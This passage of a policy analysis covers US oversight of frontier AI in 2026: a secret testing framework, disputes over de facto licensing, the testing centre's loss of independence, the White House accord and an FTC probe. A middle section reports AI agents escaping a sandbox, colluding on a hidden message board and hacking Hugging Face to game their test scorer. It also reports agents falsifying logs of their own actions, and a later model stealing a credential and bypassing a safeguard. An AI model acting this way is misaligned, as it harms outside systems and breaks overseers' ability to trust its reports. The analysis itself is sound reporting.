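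Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from anonymous people who attended those meetings or heard about them, mostly as reported by Axios. In the table, "confirmed" means that a fact appears in the June order or the White House has acknowledged it.

| Question | Confirmed | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The NSA's director decides, with the help of a classified test of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" mean |
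| Who reviews them? | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to develop the classified test | Officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge | Which agencies, and who settles a disagreement |
| How long? | Up to 30 days | Companies should submit versions close to release | When the period starts, and what happens if officials want longer |
| Under what protection? | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whether the limits apply to the developer's employees, the government's or both |
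| Who else gets early access? | "Trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together | Roughly 100 organisations had access by early August | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Open-weight models? | Nothing | Exempt for now | The official reason, and whether a developer could volunteer one |

The reported definition of a covered model could include more kinds of risk than the June order, which deals only with hacking. "National-security risks" could also mean biological weapons or even loss of control. But the definition is limited to "state-of-the-art" models, which, read literally, would exempt a model as dangerous as Mythos once better ones existed. Axios's sources did expect many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

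Officials reportedly told companies to send models that were nearly ready for sale. This timing makes sense if the aim is to protect the public from a product, since earlier versions may behave differently and lack the final safeguards. But a company may use a powerful model internally for months before it is ready for customers. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test involving an unreleased model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that had backed the government in the Anthropic litigation, wants developers to disclose any system at or above their most advanced level, whatever its stage of development.

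One reported rule, which limits employees' access, might address part of this problem. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interpreted it to mean that a company's own staff could use a model less during the review. If so, the framework would briefly restrict internal use, which most earlier proposals overlooked. However, Axios's report did not specify whose employees it meant, and the rule may only be intended to protect the model from theft.

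### Why open-weight models are exempt

The exemption may seem odd, because a check before release would be more useful for an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw afterward, than for a closed one. The framework reportedly also states that it does not restrict open models that are already out.

Officials have not explained the exemption, but several reasons are likely. The administration had supported open-weight models since its 2025 Action Plan. Nvidia, which develops such models and sells the chips they run on, had staff in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The open models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to give the NSA their unreleased models under a voluntary American programme.

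American developers of open models disagree about whether the exemption helps them. Nolan reported that they avoid a delay that competitors with closed models face, but that some fear customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to include open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

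### Secrecy and requests for disclosure

Trump's order allows the government to classify the test that decides which models are covered, but it does not make the rest of the framework secret. The White House official who confirmed the framework did not claim it was classified, and told Axios the government had no plans to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

The Daily Signal reported two reasons for keeping the framework secret: national security and the fact that the document is still evolving. The security argument is good for the test itself, because publishing it could reveal to an adversary what American agencies look for and let a developer train a model to score just under the threshold. The argument is much weaker for details such as deadlines and the criteria for trusted partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had opposed the 90-day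 review in the May draft, accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

De Mooy pointed to export controls as a model. For decades the government has published some technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. This is harder to do for AI because hacking skill has no single measure like key length. Officials could still publish a rough screen and keep the detailed tests secret.

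Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. He argued that the agencies involved have no executive privilege, which is the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential. He also argued that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". The government could reply that the document is still evolving and therefore not final, but it had already told reporters that the framework was complete.

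Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, according to the Center for American Progress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that officials were making policy inside the national-security agencies, where the public could not question it. The AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public and said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

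None of this persuaded the White House to publish the framework, which CBS News found was still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the website Lawfare, still listed as unanswered which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

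### The de facto licensing argument

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Lawfare analysis, argues in a piece for the Center for American Progress that AI companies face de facto licensing, meaning they need government approval to release a model although no law requires it. In his account, the government asks a company to hold back a model, it has punished a company that resisted, other companies now comply, and a model goes on general release only after officials are satisfied. He says that no single step creates a licensing system but that together they amount to one.

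The White House says that it only makes requests, and that any tests or meetings are voluntary. Governments ask companies for many things without anyone calling it regulation. For instance, a bank may agree to delay an announcement because the police want time to make an arrest. But a request stops being purely voluntary when the company has reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

Conner's evidence for such consequences is the shutdown of Anthropic's models two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview. This is only one case, and officials had a security finding to justify it. Conner allows that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic denies that it refused to fix the problem. But other companies had reason for that fear whether Anthropic had refused or was still negotiating, because either way they learned that a disagreement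 with the government could take their product off the market within hours.

OpenAI's compliance fits this account, but fear was not its only motive. It had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the shutdown, and a company that sells a model with serious hacking capabilities has its own reasons to release it carefully. OpenAI said in its announcement that the release was phased partly because of the model's new capabilities and the limits of the company's own tests. These motives do not explain the government's part in approving customers, which OpenAI had not expected and did not want.

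The White House's strongest reply is that nobody approved the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's release of the model after the tests does not prove that officials could have stopped it. But OpenAI waited until it had what it called a green light, and Lutnick reportedly wanted the government to approve the release as well as test the model. Both sides acted as if the broad release depended on the government's agreement.

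Conner's argument is convincing as a description of how the two leading companies had to behave in the summer of 2026, but it is much less certain for the period after August. Both main examples come from before the framework existed, when OpenAI was openly asking for a "repeatable process" to replace improvised negotiations. The framework may have made those negotiations a permanent requirement, or it may have given companies an optional review with a time limit. The White House could settle much of this by publishing the framework.

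The people who call the system licensing do not all want the same thing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted in early June that the voluntary programme would become involuntary preapproval, and declared the prediction correct on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. He has a point about arbitrariness, because a licensing law would normally set the standard a company must meet and a deadline for the decision.

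But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the order as ruling out an "FDA for AI" while creating the measuring tools that a proper licensing system would need, and considers this a stronger foundation than Biden's order. De Mooy also accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects that officials have kept too much discretion over how they do it.

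### Authority, speech and the courts

De Mooy notes that Trump could not make companies hand over their models without a statute such as the Defense Production Act. The administration avoids this problem by calling the framework voluntary. But the more convincingly critics show that companies have no real choice, the more the government needs a statute, and it has not named one. Export-control law is the obvious candidate, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a customer who uses a model on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers.

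The free-speech objection depends partly on whether model weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) regards this as unclear but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. Informal government pressure can also be unconstitutional. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but pressed distributors to stop selling some of them by suggesting they might be prosecuted.

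The comparison is limited, since a model that can break into a computer does more than express ideas. The claim would probably be strongest for a developer that wants to publish its model's weights for anyone to read and modify, but the framework excludes those models. Conner worries more about what closed models are allowed to answer. He points out that the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", and says it could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. There is no evidence that it has done so, but any such demand would be private, and OpenAI's "many changes" remain private too.

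Judges may never decide these questions. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, and by its own terms, the June order creates no rights enforceable in court. Just Security argued that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass judicial accountability. Companies also have a commercial reason not to sue, because a lawsuit would probably take longer than the delay it challenged and would antagonise the officials reviewing their next model.

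De Mooy would require officials to give written reasons, with secret details removed, so that a company could contest the decision by appealing to a different authority. If the review period ended without a decision, the company could release the model. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. Deadlines like De Mooy's carry some risk, because a hard problem might take longer than 30 days to understand, but her scheme would still let officials restrict the model after that if they named a legal power and gave their reasons.

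### The testing centre

Much of the government's technical knowledge of frontier models is in CAISI, the small Commerce Department centre that tested both Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6. The department set it up under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. Companies took part voluntarily then too. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety.

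The institute's future looked doubtful when Trump returned. In February 2025, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* described fears of deep staff cuts. A former senior Commerce official warned that being "allergic" to the word safety would eventually leave the government knowing less about the most powerful models. The institute survived, but in June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to techyes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*, he said it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and also study foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

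The centre's workload then grew, particularly after Mythos. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It also evaluated Chinese models. But no statute sets out these responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out, so an administration can add or remove them at will.

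The centre's leadership was unstable at the same time. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished the hiring process. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) first reported the change. Fall resigned after roughly three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The department gave no reason. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reported that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director while keeping his other job. It also noted that the White House had not named the centre among the agencies developing Gold Eagle.

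In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites the Wall Street Journal for this and describes a fight inside the administration over who should review models and how much the public should see. That month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, defended the centre's research in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), telling officials that more of this work would help American companies that build models and benchmarks. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

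### Reporting to the White House

By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had six months earlier invited the two men to help manage the centre.

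The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November, in a story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff, told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics quoted in the story feared that the White House could politicise the centre's work, or alter or play down its findings to please the technology industry. Officials who distrust a company could just as easily exaggerate a flaw in its model. Kratsios and Cairncross also run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the same people supervise the testers and negotiate with the companies, a company can't be sure that findings about its model are based only on technical evidence.

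The centre was always less independent than a court or a central bank. It belonged to a department whose secretary had signed the order against Anthropic, and it had no law of its own to protect it. Its main protection was publishing its work, because other researchers could check the results and would notice if the conclusions suddenly changed. Now that it has stopped publishing, the change in who it answers to matters more.

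There is also a case for moving the centre closer to the president. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and some people told the Associated Press that more White House attention could bring more money. A White House official speaking to The Information attributed the transfers to coordination problems. That is plausible, since the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department and at least two White House offices had all been involved in reviewing models.

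The White House did not answer the Associated Press's questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership in the technology.

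## Extinction warnings and the White House accord

On 8 July 2026, the day before it released GPT-5.6 to everyone, OpenAI began internally testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. By 11 July, hundreds of the AI agents being tested were breaking into another company's servers. By the end of September, leading figures at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, and Anthropic had reportedly warned investors that its technology could threaten humanity's existence. Trump refused to slow the industry down. On 29 September, he and executives of six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal and external checks.

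### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, and the other was Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

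Two people from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

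OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. Those agents began looking for a way to fool the automated program that scored the test, which led to the attack. The investigators think the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

The agents' written reasoning is more worrying than their aim. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be broadly useful, and because they tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was building up, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators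 saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program rather than people, but people also read those records to find out what an agent has done.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. It was a small-scale loss of control that lasted a few days and involved no malicious user. Nothing in the report suggests that the agents wanted power or meant to harm anyone. The attack declined from 12 July, by which time many of the agents' runs had ended and they had found little that helped them cheat.

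The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI did not pay them and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it could remove any non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

Other companies had similar incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during Anthropic's tests and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta also disclosed an incident. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

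### A more capable model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 had not reached. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it widely on 3 September with stronger protections, described in the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

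Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that attackers could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That reassurance weakened on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the model's safeguards off and nobody actively defending the network.

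The institute's September evaluation covered Astra's behaviour as well as its skill. Astra attempted supply chain attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In such an attack, the intruder corrupts a component that many other programs use, so the damage spreads to everyone who installs it.

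Socket also describes a simulation in which Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks against Sol's 73. In one flagged case Astra took a credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a script to get around a safeguard. At Astra's rate of about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, a million such tasks would produce more than 600. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

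The newer model misbehaved less often in that simulation, but it could do much more damage when it did. The people asking for a slowdown worried about this combination.

### What the companies asked for

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number passed 1,200 within a day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, from the newsletter thezvi, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter as companies.

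The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. If AI systems do most of the building of their successors, the people responsible may have little time to examine one model before the next arrives. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

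Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow development if it ever became necessary. These would presumably include tools for one country to check that another had stopped training a model. The request was smaller than many accounts of a "slowdown" imply, because building such tools would not commit any government to using them.

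Executives went further during the summer. Altman, long a leading advocate of fast development, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. By September Amodei was one of the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The next day Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

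OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model is more persuasive than a signature on a letter because it costs the company money. But the decision depended entirely on the company's judgement, which had already failed once that year. On the day of Altman's interview, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

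Anthropic's warning to investors came out in the same week, in a leaked prospectus seen by Reuters. In the document, prepared for its share sale, the company wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks this is, though few companies would need to include such a warning. The same document set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

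Axios described the people who believe this and still build the technology as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. If Anthropic stops, OpenAI takes its customers and may build the dangerous system anyway, and the same holds with the companies reversed. This explanation is convenient for the companies because it lets each race while blaming the others, but the incentive it describes is real.

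### Trump's answer

Trump responded on 13 September during his visit to Ireland. He downplayed the need to check AI's development, blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said he did not want to give up America's edge over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics. Later that month he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", and on the day of the accord he promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

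**The danger is exaggerated.** Trump offered little support for this view, but there is a reasonable case for it. No AI system has caused a catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a better test score on computers that OpenAI provided. A system that threatened humanity would have to keep acting for a long time against people determined to stop it, and nobody has shown that current training methods will produce such a system.

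This is a reason to think that extinction is unlikely, and many people who want precautions would agree, but it doesn't justify leaving AI exactly where it is, since governments routinely prepare for disasters they do not expect. The events of the summer also made it harder to dismiss the danger of AI systems joining together against their developers' wishes, which a sceptic could have called science fiction before July. After the METR report, people mainly disagreed about how capable such systems could become and whether their developers would notice in time.

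Trump said "negative forces" were behind the warnings but did not identify them. The companies' motives are open to suspicion, because a rule that slowed everyone would protect whoever was ahead, and frightening claims about a product can make it seem more powerful to investors. But these motives explain Amodei's statements better than they explain the letter, in which more than a thousand employees asked for restraints on an industry that pays them well. Altman had spent years arguing for speed, and his company competes bitterly with Anthropic.

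The most damaging facts about the break-in came from OpenAI's transcripts, which made its own product look terrible. Officials could have asked to see the transcripts, whatever they thought of Amodei.

One argument against slowing down is that it would give China the lead. On 29 September, Trump described AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place". This is a strong argument against a pause by American companies alone, but a weaker answer to the open letter, whose signatories had asked for an international effort because nobody wanted to stop first.

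Trump also opposed working with China. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, saying the United States was already ahead. His position has some logic, because a country that is behind gains more from a joint slowdown than the leader does. Xi Jinping's interest in one may therefore have little to do with safety. Verification would also be hard, because a government could hide a training run much more easily than a missile silo. But the leader usually has the most bargaining power, and a lead that Trump himself called large could survive a short delay. Winning the race would also be worth little if the winner could not control its own AI.

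Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that once officials treat American technological primacy as a matter of national security, they can call any slowdown a strategic danger. By that reasoning, evidence of loss of control can never count in favour of slowing down, because every delay weakens national security by definition. A consistent security policy would have to compare the danger of slowing down with the danger of losing control.

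### The United Nations and the channel with China

Few other governments took Trump's side. As countries discussed AI at the UN General Assembly in late September, Gold (2026) described the administration and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that development must accelerate without governments setting ground rules. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, she noted that even Xi's position differed from Trump's. Governments that do not have leading AI companies may find it easy to agree, since Americans would bear most of the burden of a slowdown. Al Jazeera reported that in November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

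Trump did agree to one modest measure with Beijing. During Xi's visit to Washington the week before the accord, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. If AI agents from an American company's test broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The Hugging Face incident made such a misunderstanding a practical worry.

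A channel of this kind helps after an incident has begun, but it does not limit what either country builds or require either to test anything. Trump seems to have wanted to go no further, because by 2 October he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

### What the companies signed

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Anthropic's Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Huang, xAI's Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign. The White House called the document an accord on "Super Intelligence". Its title was "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the terms. The text fits on one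 page, with the signatures on another.

The accord opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies had told the government that they could not manage the danger separately, but the accord made each of them responsible for managing its own part.

The signatories then listed four layers of checks.

Under the accord's clause on internal controls, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how far their behaviour matches what its developers intend), both in training and after deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies are also to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". That phrase obviously comes from the summer's incidents. Because the clause covers training, it applies to models that nobody outside the company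 has used, whereas the government's testing framework reportedly concentrates on models close to release. The accord does not list loss of control by name, though monitoring alignment would cover much of it.

An internal team has to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed. If OpenAI's executives did ignore warnings before the break-in, a team with real authority might have made that harder. But the accord lets the company decide how much authority the team has and whether it can stop a training run.

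The clause on an outside auditor or evaluator is potentially the most valuable in the accord. Its worth depends on what the outsider may see, how long the work may take and who controls the report, none of which the accord settles. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives an idea of what METR thinks an investigation needs. Investigators should be able to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs taught them to misbehave. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, but METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI. A critic commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted access and editorial independence like that of the federal board that investigates air crashes. A company could satisfy the accord by giving an outsider much less than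 METR had.

A board committee of independent directors receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and makes sure the company deals with what they find. This gives the auditor someone to go to when executives won't listen. It would probably work best where directors can overrule the chief executive in practice. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so an independent committee there would have less leverage.

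After the four layers, the companies promise to meet regularly to write standards and best practices as models improve. The final clause says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### How binding the accord is

News reports disagree on whether the document says companies "must" or "should" implement robust processes. webindia123 uses "must" and writes that the document "mandates" the checks. Mascellino, who goes through the text clause by clause, uses "should". The weaker word fits a document that creates no new regulatory requirements. But the closing paragraph is firmer, with the signatories adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

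The accord sets no penalty for a company that does nothing and names nobody to enforce its terms. Companies do not have to publish an auditor's findings or even name the auditor, so a customer could know that a company had signed but have no way of learning whether it had followed through. The accord also does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop, which is the main thing the advocates of pacing had wanted someone to decide.

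Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Newsweek, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objected that AI cannot conceive of morality and that boardrooms are not known for it. The first objection is irrelevant, since the promise binds executives, not their models. The second is fair. A moral commitment works when breaking it is embarrassing, which requires someone to find out about the breach.

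The four layers resemble a listed company's checks on its accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. The accord copies the parts of that system that a company can set up by itself. The financial checks also began as voluntary practices, but in the United States the law now requires the outside audit, auditors work to common standards, a public body inspects them and shareholders can read the result.

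### The 2023 commitments, and the case for signing

In July 2023, President Biden's White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They promised to have their systems tested internally and externally before release, protect model weights better, and research AI's social risks. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits.

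The new accord is weaker than those promises on openness but stronger on a company's internal organisation. The 2023 list contained nothing like the board committee or the team that checks the controls. The accord also deals more directly with models still in training. The promise to meet and write best practices is hardly new, because OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded a joint body for much the same purpose in the same month as the 2023 promises. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had already committed to them.

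A supporter can still reasonably argue that writing a law takes years, whereas six competitors who rarely agree signed this accord in a day. Congress could later make the accord's structure compulsory, and a company that has already built that structure would have less reason to oppose such a law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance defended the general approach that day, preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

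Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. The race is the important part of his argument, because a company that finds a fault may want to stop but know that its rivals will carry on. The accord might help a careful company find a fault sooner, but it does nothing about this problem.

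Sacks, who did not sign the document, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump and, in Basu's account, treated the matter as finished. But Amodei called the document "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Amodei could sign it and Sacks could applaud it because it left that question open. Opponents in Congress blocked a safety bill the same day, so no law was about to settle the question.

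### A new name and a new group

Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era. Trump also asked Congress to put the term into law, since an executive order cannot change the wording of existing statutes.

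The change is mostly cosmetic, but it is awkward because researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly everything. The extinction warnings are largely about such systems. When officials use the same word for a chatbot that helps people navigate government services, they lose the usual way to distinguish it from the systems that worry people.

On the day of the accord, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). It first met in mid-October. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has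 a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026) described its aim as regulating AI without losing the American advantage.

The group's members could matter more than its remit. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company disclosures and audits, so he knows what would make the accord's third and fourth layers effective. As intelligence director, he can see classified assessments that the Commerce Department's testers may not. Bessent had pushed for a government role since Mythos. A group like this could ask each company for its auditor's report and put pressure on any that had none.

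There is little public evidence that it has done so. The report on risks that Trump requested from his science advisers might add to it. Sacks, who co-chairs their council, may well produce a serious report, but he had already declared the companies' promises a success.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The government's most forceful response to the incidents came from the Federal Trade Commission, which had no part in the accord. In mid-October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

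The commission can use its existing power over deceptive practices to investigate whether a company told customers its systems were safe while its own staff warned otherwise. It can also subpoena the internal documents that METR's investigators had to request. The investigation is more surprising because Trump, in his 2025 Action Plan, told the commission to make sure its older investigations did not burden AI.

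It could also give the accord some legal force that the signatories may not have intended. They wrote that the checks would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. If a company advertised that promise and never hired an auditor, the commission might treat it as deceptive. The company would reply that the word "should" is not a promise, and the outcome would be uncertain.

However, consumer law is poorly suited to the larger danger. It covers what companies tell their customers, and a company doesn't deceive anyone about the risk of catastrophe if it openly admits that risk, as Anthropic reportedly did in its prospectus. The investigation could still change how the companies behave. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, and in November California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

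## Chinese open-weight models and Nvidia's chip sales

The White House accord, the testing framework and the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas all concern American companies. In September 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, warned about the hacking capabilities of a Chinese model that anyone could download. The administration has discouraged the use of such models without banning them. Meanwhile, it has loosened limits on selling China the Nvidia chips used to train and run AI.

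### What the testing centre found

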